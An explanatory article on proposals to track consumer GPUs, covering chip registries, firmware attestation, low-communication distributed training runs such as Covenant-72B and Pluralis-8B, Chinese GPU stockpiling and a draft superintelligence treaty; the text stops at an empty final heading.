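# Tracking consumer GPUs: global registries, firmware mandates and their feasibility

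## What tracking consumer GPUs would mean and why it is proposed

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires repeating the same arithmetic for millions of pixels. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, also requires simple arithmetic on a huge scale, and researchers have used GPUs for it since about 2010. The chip usually sits on a graphics card with its own memory and fans, and people tend to call the whole card a GPU.

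Manufacturers sell consumer GPUs for gaming or desktop work and build data-centre GPUs for servers. The United States already restricts where the most advanced data-centre GPUs may go, and some researchers have proposed a registry that would record each one's owner and location. Tracking consumer GPUs would extend that kind of oversight to the cards in homes and small offices. No country runs a registry of consumer GPUs. The question comes up because groups have started to train AI models on hardware at many sites connected by the ordinary internet, and controls aimed only at large data centres could miss this training.

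### How consumer and data-centre GPUs differ

The American chip designer Nvidia sells GPUs for both consumers and data centres. Its top gaming card is the GeForce RTX 5090, and its newest data-centre GPU is Rubin.

Memory is the plainest difference. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 32 gigabytes for the card, while Nvidia lists 288 gigabytes for a single Rubin data-centre GPU. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, have to fit in memory while the chip works on them. At two bytes per parameter, 32 gigabytes holds about 16 billion parameters, and training needs a good deal of working space as well. The Rubin GPU also reads its memory about ten times faster, at 19.2 terabytes per second against the 1.8 that HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* gives for the gaming card.

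Large models do not fit on one chip of either kind, so the links between chips matter as much as the chips. Nvidia puts 72 Rubin GPUs in a rack and joins them with NVLink, its own connection, which moves 3 terabytes per second in and out of each GPU. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink, so several of them in one machine have to exchange data through PCI Express, a PC's much slower general-purpose slot for add-in cards. Cards in different houses can exchange data only over home broadband.

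GPU prices are rising quickly. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999 in 2025. By 15 November 2026, the cheapest models at Newegg, a large American online shop, cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. The entry-level RTX 5050 started at $420 in the United States, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that Nvidia plans to charge its largest customers $55,000 per Rubin GPU. At that price, the best data-centre chip would cost about eight times as much as the best gaming card does now, compared with more than 25 times the card's launch price.

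Nvidia also restricts the use of GeForce cards through the licence for their driver, the software that lets an operating system use a graphics card. The terms state that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. The Register (2018) dated the clause to the turn of 2017–18. Nvidia said it had not built the cards for data centres, but DatacenterDynamics reported that many people saw the clause as a way to make customers pay for the more expensive server chips. The licence covers only the software, not the sale of the hardware, and a customer who breaches it loses the licence and must destroy all copies of the driver.

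Gaming cards apparently still end up in servers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) described large numbers of them going there instead of into PCs. Consumer and data-center GPUs differ partly in hardware and partly in who the maker says they are for.

US export law draws the line in the second way. High-end consumer GPUs need a licence for export to China but can qualify for an exception because they are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers", according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote the study before OpenAI released GPT-5. It advised the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, to keep the distinction for the time being, because chip designers could game any technical definition proposed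 by then. The study also cited news reports of Chinese workshops that fit consumer GPUs with more memory or rebuild them in a shape that suits servers. Any registry would face both problems, because it would need a rule for which cards count, and a card could change category after its owner had registered it.

### Why governments look at compute

Compute is the field's word for computing power, or for the total number of calculations that go into training a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). The standard case for regulating it comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI also depends on data, algorithms and trained models, but anyone can copy those as files. Chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues give four properties that follow from this or add to it:

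- Large-scale training is detectable, since it often takes thousands of chips in a big building that uses a lot of power.
- Chips are excludable: a seller can refuse to hand one over.
- Compute is quantifiable, so a regulator can set a number and check it.
- The supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms in control of several of the key steps.

Lawmakers already use the third property. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU relies on the developers' own figures and has no independent technical way of checking them. Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, also gives figures for the fourth property. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the more advanced levels of miniaturisation,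 and three companies (TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States) dominated the most advanced production.

Only some of this carries over to gaming cards. Their supply chain is also concentrated, since TSMC makes the chip in the RTX 5090 as well. Detectability mostly disappears, and excludability is much weaker because shops sell the cards to anyone with a credit card. One card's compute is easy to quantify, but nobody can add up the compute of a large group of cards without knowing which ones are working together.

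Data centres are easier to detect than scattered consumer GPUs because their electricity use is concentrated. By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt site holds about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including cooling and other equipment. An electricity company can hardly overlook a customer of that size, and Ansari notes that infrared imaging can pick up the heat of an undeclared data centre. An RTX 5090 draws at most 575 watts, less than many electric heaters. If 40,000 households each ran one at full power, the cards would draw 23 megawatts in total, but the load would be spread over 40,000 meters and would look like people playing games.

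Even in data centres, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm. They also work best for the largest training runs. BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is less than Nvidia's figures imply for one rack of Rubin GPUs today, and about what 260 RTX 5090s draw at full load.

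The reason for tracking consumer GPUs is that training could move to places where nobody can see it from outside. A government that wants to know about all large training runs would then have to get its information from the chips or their owners. Ansari thinks that if distributed training (training one model on hardware at several sites) keeps scaling up, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to physically spot the largest training runs.

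Not everyone who favours governing compute wants to track consumer GPUs. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry as one option, but by "AI chips" they mean high-end data-centre chips, and the first safeguard they recommend is to exclude small-scale AI compute from governance. Their concerns include personal privacy and the concentration of power in whoever holds the controls. A registry of gaming cards would contradict that advice. Ansari also reports a broader objection from Mueller, a sceptic, who sees no real difference between AI compute and any other computing spread over a network. On that view, governments could regulate AI compute in general only by controlling every connected computer in the world.

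The IAPS study is this literature's best attempt to estimate the scale of the problem, and it gives some support to both sides. It estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could gather hundreds of thousands of consumer GPUs over ten years, perhaps millions, which would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly. It also estimated that data-centre GPUs would be about three times faster than consumer GPUs at training large models in 2025 and five times faster by 2035, and that the whole stockpile would provide at most a fifth as much compute as AI chips made in China. However, IAPS considered a single buyer building a supercomputer. Hundreds of thousands of cards in one place would be detectable from their power use, like any other data centre, so the estimate has little bearing on cards that stay in people's homes.

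### Firmware, roots of trust and attestation

Some kinds of tracking depend on the GPU reporting on itself, but its owner might falsify those reports. An owner can replace the operating system and modify or swap the driver. Firmware, the software stored on the device that runs before and beneath the operating system, is harder to change. The manufacturer normally signs it, which means attaching a code that only the holder of the manufacturer's secret key can produce.

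Ansari, drawing on a report by the research organisation RAND, describes how this works on the H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory. Each time the chip starts, a built-in circuit checks the firmware's signature and blocks any version that fails. The keys and the circuit are together called the root of trust because every later guarantee depends on them. In a process called attestation, the chip sends an outside party, on request, a signed report identifying itself and the firmware it runs. If the outside party finds the signature valid, the report came from a genuine chip and nobody altered it on the way.

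Nvidia designed these features so that customers could rent GPUs in the cloud without having to trust the cloud company, and the RAND report warns that they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. Such an attack is a greater risk for a gaming card than for a chip in a locked data center, because the card is in the home of the person the scheme is supposed to check, who may have the tools to tamper with it. A scheme for consumer GPUs would therefore need stronger protection than the H100 has, on a product that sells for much less.

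### Four things that tracking can mean

"Tracking" can refer to at least four different aims, and their hardware requirements differ greatly. The last column of the table gives Ansari's ratings of how ready each method is, where "near-term" means that the method needs engineering work but no basic research. The ratings are for AI chips in general, and nearly all the evidence behind them comes from data-centre hardware, so they are probably optimistic for gaming cards.

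| Aim | What could supply it | Firmware needed? | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the GPU | Sales records and registration by owners | No | Near-term |
| Where it is | A declared address, or timed replies from the chip | Only to check the address | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| What it is computing | Counters on the chip, or signed reports about the workload | Yes | Needs research |
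| Whether it may run | A licence that the chip checks | Yes | Near-term on existing security features; needs research to withstand determined attackers |

A registry can track who owns each GPU without any change to the card. The manufacturer gives each card a unique number, shops record who bought it, and owners report when they resell it. The registry's accuracy depends on how accurately people report this information.

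A registry can also hold an address, but only the one that the owner gave. The usual proposal for checking it is to send the GPU a challenge from a trusted server and time the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The signature has to come from a key that the owner cannot copy to another machine, and protecting that key requires firmware and the root of trust. A real-time registry, to which devices report continually, needs them too, because an owner with something to hide would switch off an ordinary reporting program.

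Finding out what a GPU is computing is even harder. The H100 already has counters that track its calculations, data traffic and power use. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement, because they were made for debugging and can be reached through the firmware's own interfaces. Even an accurate count would show only how many operations the GPU had run, and someone who plays games every evening also runs an enormous number. In cooperative cloud data centres, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but cloud providers already collect those readings and nobody collects them in homes. Proper metering would require new chips, so the cards already in people's computers would lack it. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would take another four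 years to spread widely enough.

The fourth aim is to control GPUs as well as monitor them. RAND describes a design called offline licensing, in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, and the owner has to obtain a new one to restore it. A government could then refuse to renew the licence of a card that is in an unauthorised country or held by an unauthorised user. Ansari regards the main objection to remote shut-off as political, since whoever issues the licences could disable hardware in other countries. If consumer GPUs were licensed this way, the issuer could also disable hardware in private homes.

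No consumer GPU registry exists to study, so the evidence on feasibility has to come from cases that each resemble one part of it. Covenant-72B, which its developers trained over the internet, is evidence on whether scattered hardware can train a serious model. A draft treaty on superintelligence contains the most detailed plan for a chip registry, though not one for gaming cards. Several countries register mobile phones, which like graphics cards are numerous, privately owned and often resold. Nvidia once used firmware to limit what its own gaming cards could do, and buyers had strong reasons to get round it. Engineers have tested using signal delay to check the location of data-centre chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks for exported chips but exempts consumer GPUs. The closest comparison for the size of the administrative job is the changes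 that the United States made to its export controls after 11 September 2001.

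## Covenant-72B and training across scattered GPUs

The case for tracking consumer GPUs depends on how much training scattered hardware can do. Developers have trained models with tens of billions of parameters over the ordinary internet, but the best-known of these runs, Covenant-72B, used data-centre GPUs. A later run that relied mostly on consumer GPUs used about a sixteenth as much compute.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two uses of the term "distributed training". It can mean a large company linking several of its own data centres, or a looser group pooling machines over the internet with no central point of control. Company sites remain easy to detect, so consumer GPUs are relevant only when people pool machines.

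### How low-communication training works

In each training step, a GPU processes a batch of text and calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter. When many GPUs train copies of one model, they normally average their gradients after every step to keep the copies identical. A data centre's network can handle that traffic, but home broadband can't. Typical home upload speeds are around 60 megabits per second (Mbps), according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing. At that speed, ordinary training of a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years.

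The usual solution is to communicate less often. Most current methods build on the one that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. The name is short for "distributed low-communication", and one round works like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each participant trains alone for a fixed number of steps, 500 in the main experiment.
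3. Each participant subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives its total change for the round.
4. The participants average these changes and use the average to update the shared model, which everyone then copies for the next round.

Suppose k participants start from parameters θ, and participant i ends its local steps with parameters θᵢ. The average change is Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ). Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the participants' models. Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current update.

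With eight participants and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo required 500 times less communication than ordinary training on the same amount of data. The resulting model also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02 against 15.30. Lengthening the gap between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The models were small, though, with at most 400 million parameters.

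Participants can also send less data by rounding each number to a few bits (quantisation) or sending only the largest changes (sparsification). Both methods lose information, so each participant usually records what it left out and adds it to a later message (error feedback).

The participants' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and the resulting loss of quality grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI calculated from published experiments that going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same trend continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same result.

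DiLoCo also has to wait for its slowest participant. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version from Google that removes that wait. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and exchanges pieces of the model with a central program. The program can go ahead once a single group has reported, but waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text.

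The team tested this on models of up to 9 billion parameters and matched the quality of ordinary training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for the ordinary method. The system also worked with two types of chip in the same run. These results are encouraging for pooled training, because home computers differ in speed and drop out without warning. But all the real hardware was Google's own AI chips on a data-centre network, so the tests provide little evidence about how the system would perform over home connections.

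### Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In *Covenant-72B*, they described the run as the largest of its kind at the time. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

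Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B's training without approval. The project ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. A program called Gauntlet checked whether each participant's changes made the model better at predicting text, and chose which changes to use. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, which helped catch participants who copied others' work.

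In each round, participants trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged their changes through online storage. To compress a change, the software divided it into blocks of 4,096 numbers and kept only the largest 64 in each. It stored the value of each kept number in 2 bits and its position in 12, which reduced a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146.

Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds per round on average, with uploads limited to 110 Mbps and downloads to 500 Mbps. By that measure, the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time training. The 70-second average is hard to reconcile with the speed limits. Even after compression, each participant's change comes to about 2 gigabytes, which would take nearly two and a half minutes to upload at 110 Mbps. Downloading the changes of 19 other participants at 500 Mbps would take another ten minutes. The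 connections may therefore have been faster than the stated limits. At the stated speeds, the GPUs would still have been training about 60% of the time, so slower links would have delayed the run but not prevented it.

Each participant needed at least eight B200s, data-centre GPUs from the generation before Rubin. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 contributing to each round. A round with 20 participants therefore used at least 160 GPUs, at up to 20 locations. Covenant-72B shows that a serious training run doesn't need one large site, but not that it can use gaming cards. A registry limited to data-centre GPUs could have covered all of this hardware.

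Lidin and colleagues compared the model with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 |
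| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 49.4 |

Llama 2 70B did better on five of the seven tests, but mostly by small margins. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from a short final phase of training on higher-quality data, before which it scored 62.5. The two models had different training data as well as different infrastructure, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Covenant-72B did score far higher than models from earlier pooled runs. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, scored 32.7 on MMLU. Consilience, with 40 billion, scored 24.2, about what guessing would give on a test with four choices per question.

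So pooled training in 2026 produced a model roughly as good as a leading open one from 2023. That is an achievement, but it is still far from the frontier. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 140 times as much as Covenant-72B.

### A run that mostly used consumer GPUs

In DiLoCo and Covenant-72B, every participant holds a full copy of the model. A single gaming card can't hold a large model, so a run on consumer GPUs has to split the model between machines. Pluralis Research, a company that works on pooled training, did this for Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP.

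The software, called Agora, cut the model into seven stages, each a group of consecutive layers. Each GPU held one stage, and several GPUs held copies of the same stage. Coordinating programs sent each piece of text through the seven stages in order and then back again to compute the gradients. They gave more work to faster machines and skipped any that had stopped responding.

Splitting the model creates extra traffic because each stage has to send its results to the next. Without compression, a single piece of text would produce 671 megabits at every boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbps. Pluralis designed the model so that these results could be sent at about a hundredth of the size without loss. GPUs with the same stage also had to keep their copies similar, so every 20 steps they averaged a random 5% of their parameters while training continued.

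Pluralis allowed only consumer and workstation cards, plus one data-centre model, the L40S. Of the 330 machines that outsiders contributed, 55% had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, 23% had workstation cards and 22% had the L40S. About 60 took part at any one time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but throughput held steady apart from two short drops. Training loss, which measures prediction error, was slightly higher than in a reference run on a dedicated cluster.

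Calling this a run on home computers may be misleading, because Pluralis supplied some of the machines itself. It supplied all the machines for the first and last stages, which had six layers each while the other stages had four, and it ran four machines for each stage in between. The first and last stages alone accounted for 30% of the pooled computing power.

The contributed machines also don't look much like gaming PCs. Their median main memory was 504 gigabytes and the minimum for joining was 80 gigabytes, while a gaming PC usually has 16 to 64. The median download speed was 703 Mbps. Many of the machines were probably rented servers with consumer cards in them. Avraham and colleagues mention a failure at a compute provider as one possible reason that many machines sometimes left at once.

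| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.08 × 10^22 |
| Hardware | Up to 112 H100s | At least 8 B200s per participant | Mostly consumer and workstation GPUs |
| Participants at one time | Up to 14 | Up to 20 | About 60, plus Pluralis's own machines |
| Open to anyone with the hardware? | No | Yes | Yes |

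Both open runs left extensive records. Covenant-72B's developers counted participants from a public blockchain. Pluralis ran a central admission service that stored each contributor's account, hardware and assigned stage, and a monitoring program recorded which machines were present. A government investigating a run like this could start with the organiser, without a registry of everyone's graphics cards. This approach wouldn't work for a group that had no public organiser or refused to cooperate.

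Adapting an existing model is easier than training one from scratch. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and train it further. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) presents a method for doing this on pooled consumer-grade GPUs. The method's use of compression raised throughput more than fortyfold on slow links.

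Reinforcement learning also suits scattered hardware. A model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training favours the approaches that worked. Machines that only generate attempts don't have to exchange gradients. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a run that used more than 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. Both examples suggest that pooled GPUs could matter more for modifying capable models than for creating them.

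### How many consumer GPUs a large run would need

A simple formula gives the compute that a group of GPUs can supply:

total FLOP = number of GPUs × FLOP per second per GPU × utilisation × seconds

Pluralis-8B provides realistic values for rated speed and utilisation (the share of rated speed that training achieves) in a mixed group of mostly consumer and workstation cards. During its best period, the run had about 100 GPUs with a combined manufacturer-rated speed of 39,749 trillion FLOP per second, or about 4 × 10^14 per GPU. Utilisation was 24.2%. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds.

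One GPU would therefore supply 4 × 10^14 × 0.242 × 3.15 × 10^7, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. In the same time, about 330 GPUs would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which a draft treaty on superintelligence would ban training. For Pluralis-8B's 40 days, the same formula gives 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the 3.08 × 10^22 that Avraham and colleagues measured.

330 RTX 5090s would cost about $2.2 million at the November 2026 price of $6,599 each. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take ten times as many cards, about 3,300. Both numbers are tiny next to the millions of consumer GPUs in use, which is the best argument for worrying about consumer GPUs. But the formula assumes that the cards run all year and that a bigger model would train as smoothly as Pluralis-8B did, and neither is likely in people's homes.

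Memory is the biggest problem. By a common rule of thumb, developers get the most from their compute when they train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For 10^24 FLOP, that implies a model with about 91 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill six RTX 5090s. Training also requires storing gradients and running averages for every parameter, which usually brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 46 cards for a single copy of the model. Pluralis reduced the GPU memory needed by moving some of this data to the computer's main memory, which is one reason contributors needed so much RAM.

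A bigger model also needs more stages. If each GPU held as many parameters as in Pluralis-8B, a 91-billion-parameter model would need about 75 stages instead of seven. Every piece of text would have to pass through 75 machines and back, and a shortage of machines at any stage would slow the whole run. But Epoch AI notes that widening a model's layers increases computation faster than it increases traffic between stages, so the GPUs spend relatively less time waiting for data.

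Upload speed matters too. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports training an 800-million-parameter model on eight data-centre GPUs. Without compression, training over 300 Mbps links was more than 20 times slower than over a data-centre network, and compression removed nearly all of the difference. But 300 Mbps is five times Epoch AI's figure for typical home upload speed.

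Ordinary connections slowed the training of Pluralis-8B even after heavy compression. Utilisation was 36% to 39% in the first and last stages, where Pluralis ran every machine. It was about 20% in the middle stages, which relied on contributors, partly because Pluralis kept spare machines there in case contributors left. Contributors' machines with fast GPUs and slow connections spent 1.5 to 1.9 times as long waiting for data as computing.

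The estimate for 10^24 FLOP rises from 330 GPUs to about 425 if it uses the middle stages' figures instead of the average for the whole run. If owners ran their cards for eight hours a day, it would take nearly 1,300. A quality loss like the one Epoch AI calculated for eight participants would raise the number to about 1,900. These adjustments are rough and leave out the difficulty of running so many stages. Training on cards in people's homes would probably take thousands of them, which would be harder to organise than 330 but not impossible. Pluralis attracted 612 would-be contributors, judging by their internet addresses, and had room for about 60 at a time.

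### How far pooled training could grow

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training frontier-scale models over the internet was probably technically feasible, but that pooled projects were unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. The largest pooled runs then used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years.

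To estimate how long such fast growth could last, Epoch AI looked at how large other pooled computing projects had become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A network of that size could supply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could pay for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimated that the growth could last three to six years. The upper end is based on Bitcoin, though, which pays its participants, most of whom use specialised machines, so Folding@home is the better guide to what owners of ordinary computers might contribute.

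The two 2026 runs fell well short of the earlier growth rate. Epoch AI had estimated that the largest pooled runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B is within that range and Pluralis-8B is below it. Another twentyfold increase would have meant a run of about 10^25 FLOP.

Pooled training may concern governments long before it reaches the frontier, because legal thresholds are fixed while frontier training runs keep growing. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found through simulations that developers could train models above current legal thresholds on hardware below proposed registration thresholds.

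### Stockpiling consumer GPUs in China

A government or company could also collect consumer GPUs and put them in one place, which would avoid the problem of home connections. The IAPS study of Chinese stockpiling examined this possibility in three scenarios that run to 2035:

- **Baseline:** Chinese buyers import cards legally but limit their purchases to avoid provoking stricter controls.
- **Massive investment:** they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, because the United States would probably react, and treated it as an upper limit.
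- **Improved enforcement:** the United States and its allies restrict legal sales, so the buyers also have to rely on smuggling.

IAPS estimated that better policy and enforcement could cut the number of cards to about a third. A high-end consumer GPU cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offered three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS also estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast. It concluded that a stockpile could support significant AI capabilities but would fall short of the frontier.

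That speed estimate applies to cards in a single supercomputer, and scattered cards are less efficient. The Pluralis-8B run processed only 63% as much text per unit of rated computing power as a comparable run on H100s in one cluster.

Some of the study's forecasts have held up. IAPS expected the gap between the two types of GPU to widen, and Rubin's large lead in memory speed fits that. Gaming cards have lost some of their price advantage as they have become more expensive. The reports of RTX 5090s in AI servers fit the study's finding that people already used consumer cards for small and medium-sized AI work.

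IAPS also predicted that within five years a stockpile could match the compute used for GPT-5, which was then unreleased. Epoch AI's later estimates, which Rahman cites, are 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and about three times as much, 6.6 × 10^25, for GPT-5. If a stockpile could replicate GPT-4 quickly, as IAPS thought, GPT-5's total was within reach too. But GPT-5 is no longer at the frontier, so a stockpiler who matched it would still be behind the frontier models.

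The biggest known stockpile consists of data-centre chips. Three Chinese companies, including Tencent, reportedly built up about a million H20s, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*). More powerful chips also reach China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia AI chips were still arriving through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

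The H200, a data-centre GPU, can now also be exported to China legally. The think tank IFP describes a BIS rule under which US agencies review proposed H200 exports and must refuse any that would divert supplies from American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* warns that verifying who uses the chips after export is nearly impossible.

IAPS had said that demand for consumer GPUs would depend mainly on China's own chips, and also on smuggling and access to foreign cloud services. Buyers who can get data-centre GPUs have much less reason to collect gaming cards. If the United States stopped the smuggling and cut off access to foreign cloud services, consumer GPUs would become more attractive again, which would strengthen the case for tracking them.

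## The draft superintelligence treaty and other plans for chip registries

A government that wants to register GPUs has to decide how small a group of chips to record. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the minimum at about $500,000 worth of data-centre GPUs. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. Their draft treaty is the most detailed plan for a chip registry so far. No government has adopted it, and they accept that the political will does not exist yet.

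### Training limits and the duty to register

The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Other countries could join, and a new Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. The draft has three limits on training:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, developers would have to report their code, data and expected compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing.
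- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody could do further training on a model that existed before the treaty.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody could train a model at all, unless the technical body made an exception for something like medical AI.

The top limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because developers can do more with the same compute as algorithms improve. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, the two pooled training runs of 2026, would both have needed approval.

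Outsiders cannot count the FLOP a developer uses, so the draft also controls hardware. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a group of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes of memory). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university lab.

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for setting the threshold at 16. By their estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so an unregistered owner could hardly complete a banned training run. They also doubt that governments could find much smaller clusters. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The technical body could still lower the threshold, perhaps to 8.

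The first reason is weaker for the middle limit. At the same speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so someone with an unregistered cluster could illegally retrain an existing model. This is a serious gap because many people already have capable open-weight models on their computers.

Each government would have 120 days to find every covered cluster in its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site, but would still own them and could use them remotely. The government would then send the technical body a register listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to each other. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

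The technical body would also have to approve every transfer of chips, with 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

An appendix has a slower timetable. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The two-year limit conflicts with the 120-day deadline but seems more realistic for the smallest clusters.

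National governments would compile the records, and the technical body would hold them and have to pass everything it received to the United States and China. If the register included gaming cards, both governments could end up with lists of private owners worldwide.

### Inspections and whistleblowers

Someone hiding a cluster won't register it, so the draft needs other ways to find one. Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of cluster it could find. They rate satellites and power readings as helpful for finding large data centres but not clusters of 16 H100-equivalents. At that size, domestic authorities would depend mainly on mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over or store their chips, sting operations, and monitoring of the black market. Scher and colleagues rate sales records and whistleblowers as only somewhat useful for this domestic search, but very useful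 to other countries checking on a government.

A member country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. The Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block any inspection, including one of its own sites. If the council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, which may be enough for suspected data centres but is far too few to check homes.

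Members would also have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation. Scher and colleagues expect this to work because even a secret project employs many people, some of whom may fear superintelligence.

A data centre needs builders, electricians and cooling engineers, any of whom might reveal the project, whereas one person could run a few dozen gaming cards in a warehouse. A training run that pools many people's cards is harder to hide than the warehouse, because its organisers have to recruit strangers.

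### Consumer GPUs and individual owners in the draft

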